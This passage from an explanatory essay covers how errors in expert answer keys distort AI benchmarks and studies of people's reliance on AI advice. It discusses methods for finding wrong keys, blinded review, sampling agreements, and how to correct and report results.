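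Dong and colleagues treat the second figure as the main one for comparing the AI with people. The adjudicated key could still be the better guide to quality if the AI had pointed out real faults that the experts missed, but it is risky for measuring reliance. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. If the AI had shifted both the experts' judgments and the key in the same direction, some of that improvement would appear even where its comments were wrong.

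The most substantial counterexample is Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The answer key combined the opinions of five experienced chest specialists. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold under many other ways of constructing the key.

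*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one alternative, which was to score each participant against the average of the other participants' judgments instead of the specialists'. The participants' judgments came from readings made with the patient's history but without the AI. This removes two obvious sources of bias, because neither the participant's own answer nor the AI's prediction affects the key.

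The experiment's results were probably stable partly because it was large. It used 324 patient cases, so a few doubtful ones matter much less than they do among 50 knee X-rays. The team also didn't choose its cases to produce a fixed number of AI errors. The main results concern average performance, which is less sensitive to changes in the answer key than a rate of over-reliance calculated from the AI's mistakes alone.

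But both of its keys come from radiologists looking at the same kind of image, so they could share errors, and most chest conditions have no definitive test that would reveal those errors. Agreement between the keys is good evidence that the results don't depend on one panel's quirks, but much weaker evidence that they don't depend on mistakes radiologists make in common. Moehring and colleagues have published each specialist's readings alongside the participants' answers, so other researchers can rescore the experiment with their own key.

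## How can wrong answers in the key be found, and who should decide?

Experts who solve every question themselves can find most of the wrong answers in a key, but few teams have that much expert time. The recheck of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam took several groups of specialists and still left 689 questions unsettled. Many auditors therefore use AI systems to pick out suspicious questions and ask people to review only those. This takes much less expert time, but it can miss errors where the AI gives the same wrong answer as the key.

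### Questions that strong answerers get wrong

On a sound question, strong answerers should do better than weak ones. A wrong key can reverse this, because the strong ones lose the point for giving the true answer while some of the weak ones gain it by guessing the keyed answer. An auditor can look for this reversal without knowing the subject.

Suppose six AI models take a long test, and a researcher compares each model's total score with its results on three of the questions. A 1 means that the model's answer matched the key.

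| Model's total score | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |

Only one model matched the key on Question 2, but it was the strongest, so the question is probably just hard. Three models matched the key on Question 3, but the two strongest didn't, and the negative correlation makes its answer in the key suspect. The total scores come from the same key, so the method works only if most of the key is right.

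This is a simple use of item response theory, a branch of statistics that models how the results on each question depend on the ability of whoever answers it. Truong and colleagues start from one of its standard formulas, the Rasch model:

Pr(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

If the formula holds, results on every question must correlate positively with the total score and with results on every other question. The team flags the questions whose average correlation with the rest is lowest. The formula assumes that the test measures a single ability, so on a test that mixes very different skills, a sound question can have a negative correlation too.

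The team tried this on nine tests, using answers from between 40 and 91 models, and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions on each. On the test where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) were flawed. Many of these flaws weren't errors in the key. Some medical questions referred to a missing picture. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three, so a question about the number of nouns in a passage had no correct option. The reviewers saw only flagged questions, so for most of the tests nobody knows how many faults they would have found in unflagged ones.

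The audit in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a more elaborate version. Its researchers collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven tests, dropped the questions that couldn't separate the models, and fitted a curve to each of the others:

Pr(match) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The floor is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. On a sound question the ceiling should be close to 1, however hard the question is. The researchers fitted each curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted better, stronger models were less likely to match the key, and the researchers flagged the question.

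They flagged 874 questions this way. Of the top 200, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95 percent had a wrong label. In one question about Japanese business etiquette, the answer marked as better stated that women are expected to lead meetings. Some of the errors came unchanged from older tests whose questions had been reused, so a published key may include mistakes from two or three tests earlier.

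The method also missed many faulty questions. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81 percent (about 700) were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent (about 550) of the roughly 18,300 unflagged ones. So the method found a little over half of the faulty questions.

Even these figures depend on an AI. The researchers couldn't have people review 20,000 questions, so GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading the judgments of several strong models. When strong models reject a key, the method tends to flag the question and GPT-5.4 tends to confirm the flag, whether or not the models are right. The researchers tested this by removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114, and 98 percent of the top 100 flags still held up. But this test would not catch a mistake that many models share. The researchers describe the flagged questions as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

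The method also needs a large and varied panel of models. With 57 models, 97 percent of the top 100 flags proved correct, compared with 85 percent with 15 models and 71 percent with seven. Truong's team recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

### Models that agree against the key

Counting votes works almost as well. When the same researchers ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key, 91.5 percent of the top 200 had a wrong label, compared with 95 percent for the fitted curves.

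On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the key was usually wrong when models agreed on a different answer. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right on 61. An auditor who trusted the models on all 69 would therefore have been right at least 61 times, compared with at most six for the key. The 63 errors are 1.2 percent of the questions, which is a minimum because this method misses any error that the models repeat.

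Checking a key against weaker models produces more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The models scored between 55 and 78 percent. The researchers then checked by hand every question on which at most one model matched the key. They found two wrong answers in the key, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of the same high-school exam. One of these answers listed "simple random" and "stratified" sampling in the wrong order. The rest of the questions they checked were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

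The strength of a vote as evidence also depends on the kind of fault. In the earlier river question, if the keyed answer is the Yangtze, any good set of models will choose the Nile, and the auditor will find the error at once. If the keyed answer is the Amazon, which is contested, even a unanimous vote for the Nile is much weaker evidence, because the models may only be repeating the answer in most reference books.

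Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used three small models to look for faulty questions. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option, then replaced every option except the keyed answer with the name of a city. The keyed answer should then be obvious, so if the models still prefer a city, something may be wrong with the question. Of 4,000 questions from four tests, 30 failed this check. Fifteen of those asked which option did *not* fit some description, so a city was a valid answer, and in another six a city was plausible. The remaining nine were possible faults, including three wrong keys.

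To see how many flaws the method missed, Song and Park used 373 MMLU questions that experts had already rechecked, nine of which were flawed. The city names caught two of the nine (22 percent). Adding an AI classifier that looked for unclear questions and options raised this to four (44 percent), with seven false alarms. Song and Park acknowledge that nine flaws are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 3 to 60 percent for the city names alone and about 14 to 79 percent with the classifier added.

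This method is also likely to miss wrong keys in particular, because it replaces every option except the keyed one, and when the key is wrong that removes the right answer. If the river question had the Yangtze as its keyed answer, the options would become something like Lima, the Yangtze, Oslo and Nairobi. A model that would have chosen the Nile would then choose the Yangtze, the only river left, and the wrong key would look sound.

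### AI review followed by human review

A language model can also explain why a question's key may be wrong, which gives a human reviewer a specific reason to check. Truong's team tried this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They gave OpenAI's o1 model each question with its key and some other models' answers, and asked it to judge whether the question was valid, name the type of any fault and briefly explain its verdict. People then checked the verdicts. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, and 98 percent of the model's verdicts that a question was invalid were correct.

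That result is very limited evidence about wrong keys, because about 28 of the 30 faults were in the grading, where software had rejected right answers over their format. By the team's percentages, only one question was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. An AI that can spot formatting faults in school arithmetic may still judge disputed medical answers poorly.

The audit of FrontierMath is a much harder test, but Epoch AI has described its method only in outline. An AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems, and a human review followed. In its announcements, Epoch didn't name the models, give their instructions or say how many flags the human reviewers rejected.

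The AI first flagged a third of the original 350 problems, or about 117, but Epoch corrected or removed 147. So roughly 30 faulty problems, or more if some flags were mistaken, weren't among those first flagged. Either people found faults in problems that the AI had passed, or the AI reviewed the problems again. Any errors that the AI shares with the key would be among the unflagged problems, so it would be useful to know how many of those a mathematician solved from scratch.

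### When an AI helps to correct its own key

If researchers use an AI to find errors in a key and then use the corrected key to judge the same AI's reliability, the AI has influenced its own result. In a reliance study, it has also influenced the participants' results, because the key determines which advice they should have rejected.

This circularity is a problem even if people check every proposed correction and get every one right. In a set of 1,000 questions, for example, the AI and the key might each be wrong on 100. Both are wrong on 50, and on 40 of those they give the same wrong answer, so they disagree on 110 questions. Experts review those 110, find the right answer every time and correct the key.

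| | Questions | Point on the old key? | Point after the review? | Is the AI right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and key both right | 850 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI right, key wrong | 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI wrong, key right | 50 | No | No | No |
| Both wrong, different answers | 10 | No | No | No |
| Both wrong, same answer | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total for the AI | 1,000 | 890 | 940 | 900 |

The AI scores 89 percent on the old key and 94 percent on the new one, but its true accuracy is 90 percent. The new key is clearly better, since the review corrected 60 of the 100 wrong keys, yet it gives a worse estimate of the AI's accuracy. Under the old key, 50 of the AI's correct answers were marked wrong and 40 of its wrong answers were marked right, so the errors nearly cancelled out. The review fixed the first 50 but not the other 40, which raised the AI's score above its true accuracy.

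A review that checks only the questions on which the AI disagrees with the key can raise the AI's score but can't lower it, because those answers are already marked wrong. Even if the review makes no mistakes, the AI's score will be too high by exactly the share of questions on which the AI and the original key gave the same wrong answer.

The review removes all the false cases of over-reliance but leaves false cases of under-reliance. The old key marked 110 pieces of advice as wrong, of which 50 were right. The new key marks 60 as wrong, and all of them are. However, the AI gave wrong advice 100 times, and the study still counts the other 40 pieces as good advice, so it scores people who rightly reject that advice as under-reliant.

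The review can also favour one AI over another. Suppose a second AI, also right on 900 questions, played no part in the review. On the 40 questions where the key is still wrong, it gives the right answer to 20, the keyed wrong answer to 10 and another wrong answer to 10. It loses 20 points for right answers and gains 10 for wrong ones, so it scores 89 percent, and the two AIs appear to be 5 points apart although they are equally accurate.

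Epoch AI found that all the models' scores rose after the FrontierMath audit, but their ranking stayed similar. That is some reassurance, since an audit that strongly favoured one company's model should have moved it up the ranking. But it doesn't rule out errors that the leading models share. The audit's independence also matters because, as Epoch AI discloses, OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

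### A third judge

Medical researchers had the same problem when they compared new diagnostic tests with older ones. If a new test for an infection disagreed with the old one, a laboratory could run a third test on just those samples to decide who was infected. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis and have criticised it because it tends to make the new test look better than it is. They favour an independent third judge, reviewers who don't know which result came from which test, and a check on some of the cases where both tests agree. These remedies can also be applied to answer keys.

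A third judge helps only if she doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as either side. The person who wrote a disputed question can explain what it was meant to ask, but has an interest in having been right. The AI's developer has an interest in the opposite verdict, and a researcher whose main finding depends on the answer may be biased in either direction. A second AI model is a poor third judge if it was trained on the same texts as the first. The safest judge relies on evidence that neither side used. In the dispute over the ampule, for example, FutureHouse went back to the pharmacy standard and then asked an independent expert. For a mathematics problem, the evidence could be a new derivation.

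An AI can reasonably choose which keys experts should look at first, but letting it decide whether its own objection is right is much riskier. Yue and Vance's result could support letting AI models make the final decision, since the models' shared answer on disputed MMLU questions was right far more often than the key. But the researchers know this only because they had another way to establish the right answers. The models may not do as well on harder questions, where such a check takes more work.

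In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) report how senior experts judged one AI's objections. Their organisation, Forum AI, tests how well chatbots handle news and politics. Fact-checking specialists labelled claims from chatbots' answers as true or false, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. The team also built an AI judge to apply the same standard.

The specialists often disagreed on the test claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of only 0.39. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, two specialists judging the claim that "most states" openly say something about the UN Security Council could accept the same evidence and still differ on whether it amounts to "most".

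The senior fact-checking review covered more than 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the AI was right or had identified a real ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. After adding the claims that the experts had also called false, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85 percent of the AI's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

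The review is good evidence that an expert key should be rechecked when an AI disagrees with it, but it doesn't show that 60 percent of the disputed labels were wrong. Under the rules, the specialists could call a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to call ambiguous claims true. The 60 percent includes ambiguous claims that specialists labeled true in line with these rules, as well as plain mistakes. Wilde and colleagues also don't mention hiding from the reviewers which verdict was the AI's.

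The review covered only claims that the AI called false and the experts called true. The team had adjusted the AI's instructions until its verdicts matched the experts' labels as closely as possible, so any mistakes that the AI had picked up from those labels would be among the claims on which they agreed, which the review didn't check.

NewsBench's scores may also be partly circular. The AI judge for factual claims ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the four chatbots tested. It did best, with no false claim in 91 percent of its answers, compared with 75 percent for the next best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 may well have been more accurate, and the judge for political neutrality, which ran on a Claude model, didn't rank Claude first. But an AI judge is likely to miss a false claim if it would have made the same mistake, so some of GPT-5.5's lead could come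 from shared errors that the judge missed.

### Reviewers who don't know which answer is the AI's

Knowing the source of an answer can change a reviewer's verdict. Suppose that in the 1,000-question example, the AI's explanations persuade reviewers to side with it on 10 of the 50 questions where the key was right. The reviewers then replace 10 correct answers in the key with wrong ones, and the AI's score rises from 94 to 95 percent. Reviewers who distrust AI would make the opposite mistake and leave some wrong answers in the key. If reviewers can't tell which answer came from the AI, their trust or distrust of AI can't systematically favour one side.

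The doctors who regraded the knee X-rays worked this way, without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on ten hard mathematics problems, used a weaker form of blinding, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The organisers labelled the systems A, B, C and D, and two or three referees graded the answers to each problem on a four-point scale from essentially flawless to rejected. The referees knew that an AI had written each answer, but not which one. That is enough to compare AI systems fairly, but settling a dispute between an AI and a human key requires reviewers who can't tell which answer came from the AI.

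Hiding the names of who wrote each answer may not be enough, because the writing can reveal the source. If one explanation is a hurried note and the other is a page of neat numbered steps, most reviewers will guess correctly. A researcher could show only the final answers, or have someone rewrite both explanations in the same format. The reviewer could also solve the question before seeing either answer, which takes longest but best protects them from being persuaded by a wrong argument.

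Reviewers who receive only disputed questions also know that somebody has objected to each one, and may look harder for a fault. Mixing in undisputed questions gives them less reason to expect a fault, and shows how often they find one when nobody has objected. Truong's team could have compared that rate with its 84 percent.

### Checking some of the agreements

The undisputed questions have a second use, because they are the only place to find errors that the AI and the key share. In the 1,000-question example, the AI and the old key agree on 890 questions and are both wrong on 40 of them, or 4.5 percent. Suppose experts check a random sample of 200 of the 890. They should find about nine shared errors, which suggests

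890 × 9/200 ≈ 40

shared errors in all. Subtracting these from the AI's 940 points gives 900, its true accuracy. A sample won't contain exactly nine errors every time, but the estimate would fall within about 2.3 percentage points of the truth in 95 percent of samples. The experts would have to check 310 questions, including the 110 disagreements, instead of 1,000.

A much smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If the experts check only 50 of the agreements, there is about a 9 percent chance that they will find no shared errors. Even if they find none, the error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which would inflate the AI's score by about 5 points.

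The sample of questions on which the AI and the key agree has to be random. If the experts pick the agreements that look odd, they will probably find more errors per question checked, which helps repair the key, but they can't use the result to estimate how many errors remain. They also have to work out each answer themselves, because a reviewer who sees that the AI and the key agree has little reason to check the answer. FrontierMath's second reviewers apparently missed most of the faults even without seeing such agreement. If the experts learned the same misconception as the question writer, they will approve the wrong answer too, and the estimate of shared errors will be too low.

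## How should a study be designed and reported when its key may be wrong?

The best time to deal with a faulty key is before anyone answers a question. An error found later may already have affected the choice of questions, the participants' pay and the feedback that shaped their trust. The researcher can then change only how she analyses the answers and what she tells readers about the key.

### What more validation costs

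GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting the salary of Rein, its lead author. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimates that each question takes its writer 30 minutes, each of the two expert validators 15 minutes and each of the three non-experts 20 minutes. That adds up to two hours, or about $200, so $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions.

At these rates, a third expert validator adds $25 per question, or $15,000 in all, and a fourth adds the same amount. How much the extra validators help depends on why experts make the same mistakes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 20 percent of the writers' keys are wrong and validators get 92 percent of the sound questions right. A question passes only if every validator chooses the keyed answer.

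| Validators | Added cost | Confidence in a key that passes, if each validator separately shares half the writers' misconceptions | Confidence if half the misconceptions are common to the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 93% | 87% |
| 3 | $15,000 | 96% | 86% |
| 4 | $30,000 | 98% | 85% |

In the third column, each added validator halves the number of wrong keys that pass, from about 30 to 15 and then to 7 or 8, but also rejects about 30 sound questions. In the last column, the whole field shares the misconception, so the added validators never catch it. They still reject sound questions, so the set shrinks and the share of wrong keys in it rises slightly.

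The same $50 per question could instead double the time that two validators spend. That is probably a better use of the money for very hard questions, since FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have missed most of its faults because they didn't solve the problems from scratch. The money would also pay for the writer and both validators to discuss each question for ten minutes, which Rein suggested as a way to find people who agreed for different reasons. An extra validator who picks the keyed answer can't reveal whether the others agreed for different reasons.

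A reliance study needs fewer questions than GPQA did, so it can afford to check each one much more. It can also save the $100 per question that GPQA spent on non-experts, if its participants answer alone before they see the AI's advice. Fifty questions, each with half an hour of writing and four validators working for an hour each, would cost $22,500. Recruitment is also a limit, because Rein found it hard to recruit people with deep expertise, most of whom have good jobs and don't want extra work.

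Studies with simpler labelling tasks can pay for fewer repeat answers. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which workers' labels would disagree with the majority and cancelled them in advance. On two image collections, this removed over 35 percent of the repeats and preserved more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels. The method is poorly suited to an expert key because it removes the dissenting answers that would have shown an item to be contested.

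There is no standard number of answers to collect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) varied the number of ratings per item from 1 to 100 and looked for the smallest total that gave a statistically significant result. For accuracy, 500 ratings were enough under one method of resampling the data, but another required 2,500. Researchers would do better to run a similar simulation on their own pilot data than to copy the number from another study.

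### Reasons and rules to write down first

Validators should record their reasons as well as their answers. GPQA's team could attribute a quarter of its disagreements to validators' mistakes only because the validators had explained their answers. Writing a few sentences per question takes little time, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the reasons a year later.

The researcher also needs to set a rule for contested items before she sees any results. For example, she might count an item as contested if at least two of five experts still reject the keyed answer after reading the writer's reasons. She might then show participants the contested items but leave them out of the main score. Participants would then spend some of their time on items that add no data to the main result.

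The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already recommends this kind of planning for studies in which doctors read images with and without software that marks suspicious areas. These studies closely resemble hidden-truth studies. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises companies to finalize the scoring process before the evaluation starts. It also advises that the clinicians who establish the right answers, whom FDA calls "truthers", should not take part as readers.

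FDA also advises against using the software's performance on a case as a reason to add it to a study. Reliance researchers often do something similar when they choose questions so that the AI makes a fixed number of errors, which also selects for wrong keys. FDA does accept adding cases that are difficult for clinicians. A reliance researcher could likewise choose questions that people find hard, without looking at the AI's answers, but she would then need more questions to collect enough AI errors.

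### Answers that a machine can check

A study can also use tasks that don't need an expert's verdict. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives AI systems 68 open problems from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each problem is stated in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and the AI must prove the statement or its negation. A checking program confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's own check of every step. Within a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

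This removes disputes over whether a proof works. First Proof, which used written proofs, needed thirty referees for 39 submissions and would need new reviews for every system it tested.

But the program can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, and the program will correctly accept a disproof of the wrong statement. A key based on that result would mark the conjecture as false.

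Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from a public library. An AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the catalogue, reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain because the organisation's staff aren't Lean experts, and says it is seeking further review.

Some problems also have more than one reasonable translation. In an earlier project, an AI disproved the statement of an Erdős problem under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Both results are certain, but a key with a single "true" or "false" would depend on which definition the researcher chose.

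A reliance study would need problems that somebody has already settled, since an open one has no key. Researchers would also have to hide the checking program from participants, who could otherwise verify the AI's answer themselves. Formalising the material can take a lot of work. An AI's solution to one Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. No such program can check whether a contract is enforceable or a patient has pneumonia.

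### Is a realistic test worth some errors?

Rein argues that a test's most important quality is validity, meaning that it measures what its users care about. Researchers can often get very high expert agreement by scraping questions from the internet or having AI models generate them, but he thinks this frequently makes the test less valid. Testing the wrong skill is worse than leaving some mistakes in a realistic test, because it makes every score misleading, while the mistakes make only the highest scores unusable.

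This argument is strong when researchers compare how much AI systems know, or how accurate people are with and without help. A study of legal advice should probably use legal questions even if a few keys are wrong, because independent errors shrink a difference in accuracy only slightly.

It is much weaker for over-reliance, because wrong keys are concentrated in the trials where the AI seems to be wrong. Suppose a researcher will accept that up to one in ten pieces of advice scored as wrong are actually right. If the errors are independent, the key's error rate must stay below about 3.7 percent for an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, 0.6 percent for one that is right 95 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time. A study with 50 questions and a 95 percent accurate AI therefore cannot have any wrong keys.

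A faulty key also damages validity, because the study partly measures how often people side with an AI against a mistaken question writer. A reasonable compromise is to use realistic questions for the accuracy results but calculate over-reliance only on questions whose answers have independent support, such as a biopsy or the text of a statute. These questions may not be typical, so the researcher would have to limit her conclusions about over-reliance to questions of that kind.

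### What happens when doubtful items go

Dropping doubtful items after data collection is the simplest way to handle them, but it leaves an easier set, because experts disagree most on hard items. The remaining set can also have a very different balance of answers.

Keeping only the images on which experts agree can greatly change the balance between normal and abnormal cases, as the chest X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues studied show. On 162 of the 500 images, all five radiologists on the panel agreed about whether the heart was enlarged. Six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart, compared with about half of the images on which the panel split 3–2. Someone who answered "normal" every time would match the key on 96 percent of the unanimous images, while Gemini 3 matched it on 91 percent. The three radiologists who took the test scored 81 percent on all 500 images and 98 percent on the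 unanimous ones. The knee study's exclusions shifted the balance in the other direction.

Dropping doubtful items probably also lowers measured over-reliance, since people resist bad advice more easily when they can see what is wrong with it. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use.

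FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes two imaginary phone apps that diagnose skin disease with the same model. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photographs as low quality, when many of them are just hard to diagnose. To check for this effect, FDA recommends reporting how many cases were dropped and recalculating the result as if the device had failed on all of them.

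A researcher who drops questions because the key may be wrong can check whether the exclusions matter by counting the dropped answers as all wrong, then as all right. If participants answer 60 of 80 retained questions correctly and 20 were dropped, their accuracy is 75 percent on the retained set. Across all 100 questions, it would be 60 percent if they got every dropped question wrong and 80 percent if they got every one right. A conclusion that holds across that range doesn't depend on the exclusions.

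### Reporting by agreement and under several keys

A researcher can keep doubtful items and report results separately for each level of expert agreement. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this whenever the experts don't score highly. For example, Google's older Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays that split the experts, but Gemini 3 was clearly better on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of items, the number of expert answers per item and the share of positive cases at each level, so that readers can spot a level with only six positives.

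Splitting the results by level of agreement leaves less data at each level. In a study of 50 questions where the AI seems wrong on 12, three levels would have about four of those 12 questions each. That is enough to show that most of the apparent over-reliance came from disputed items, but not enough to estimate a separate rate for each level.

Researchers can score the same decisions under several keys without recruiting new participants, though they may need a second panel. For test results that are neither positive nor negative, the FDA suggests calculating one set of figures that counts them all as positive and another that counts them all as negative. The knee study did this with its indeterminate images.

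Using several keys also gives a researcher more chances to find the result she wants. If an AI has no effect and she tests it under four unrelated keys, she has a 19 percent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent level. The real risk is lower because the keys overlap, but she should still name the main key in advance and report the results under all the others.

### Correcting for an estimated error rate

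A researcher who knows roughly how many keys are wrong, but not which ones, can correct her totals with the same formula that corrects calibration results:

a = (s − eq) / (1 − e − eq)

Suppose people match the key on 58 percent of four-option questions when working alone and on 71 percent with an AI's help. If 10 percent of the key is wrong and q, the chance that a person's wrong answer matches a wrong key, is 1/3, their true accuracy with the AI is (0.71 − 0.033)/0.867, or 78 percent.

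Over-reliance can be corrected too. Suppose the AI matches the key on 75 percent of the questions, and people follow 90 percent of the advice that matches the key and 65 percent of the advice that doesn't. With 10 percent of the key wrong, the formula puts the AI's true accuracy at 83 percent, which means that 33 percent of its apparently wrong advice is right. If people follow right advice 90 percent of the time whatever the key says, their true over-reliance is

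(0.65 − 0.33 × 0.90) / 0.67 ≈ 53%

The next table repeats both corrections for other error rates.

| Assumed share of wrong keys (e) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Gain | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.0% | 71.0% | 13 points | 65% |
| 5% | 60.4% | 74.3% | 14 points | 60% |
| 10% | 63.1% | 78.1% | 15 points | 53% |
| 15% | 66.3% | 82.5% | 16 points | 37% |

The gain from the AI hardly changes across these error rates, so a researcher could safely conclude that the AI helped at any of them. But the over-reliance figure falls by more than a third as the error rate rises from 5 to 15 percent, so reporting only the middle row would overstate how precisely it is known.

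A researcher is unlikely to know the key's error rate precisely. If experts re-solve a random sample of 50 questions and find five wrong keys, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. The sample must also represent the questions in the study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines the Rogan–Gladen formula, which estimates how common something is from imperfect labels. The formula fully removes the bias when the labeller's error rates are known, but it can give a wrong answer if those rates come from labelled examples chosen for convenience. A researcher who picks 40 questions from Humanity's Last Exam therefore can't simply apply a published error rate for the whole exam to them.

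These corrections also assume that nobody shares the key's mistakes. A researcher can drop that assumption and calculate the best and worst cases, as *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does for medical AI systems scored against imperfect labels. It considers the most and the least that the system's mistakes could overlap with the labels' mistakes. True accuracy lies within *e* of measured accuracy.

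If 10 percent of the key is wrong, true accuracy in the example is between 48 and 68 percent without the AI and between 61 and 81 percent with it. The true gain could then be anywhere from −7 to 33 points, a range too wide to be much use. If only 1 percent of the key is wrong, the range narrows to 11 to 15 points. Checking the key more carefully therefore improves the result more than any choice of formula.

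### What readers should be told about the key

The most detailed reporting rules come from medicine. In its draft guidance, FDA asks companies to describe how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is and how they handled equivocal or missing cases. If clinicians supplied the answers, FDA also asks how many there were, what qualifications and information they had, whether they could see one another's answers, how the company settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

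FDA's 2007 guidance is final but, like all FDA guidance, not binding. FDA asks companies to report how many cases they planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. If no accepted reference standard exists, companies should report "agreement" and avoid terms that imply accuracy. If their estimates depend on a statistical model, they should show how the results vary under different assumptions. FDA also says it knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree.

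When nobody has established the right answer, "followed advice that differed from the panel's majority" is more accurate than "over-relied". A researcher who corrects the key should report the original result beside the new one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) urges readers to distinguish the two, and notes that its corrections cover only some of the errors, so the true gap between the original and corrected results may be larger. Publishing each expert's answers and reasons would also let others rescore the study.

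None of this has to take much space. For an invented study of 60 medical questions, a single paragraph could read:

*Two physicians wrote the questions and the key. Three others, who saw neither the key nor the AI's answers, spent up to an hour on each question, and all three gave the keyed answer to 51. A pharmacist settled the other nine from published standards without knowing whose answer was whose. She upheld three keyed answers, changed four and judged two questions contested. The main analysis leaves out those two, under a rule set before the study. Participants followed wrong advice in 62 of 200 trials (31 percent), compared with 38 percent under the original key. The AI improved accuracy by 6 to 9 points under every version of the key, including those that scored the contested questions each way.*
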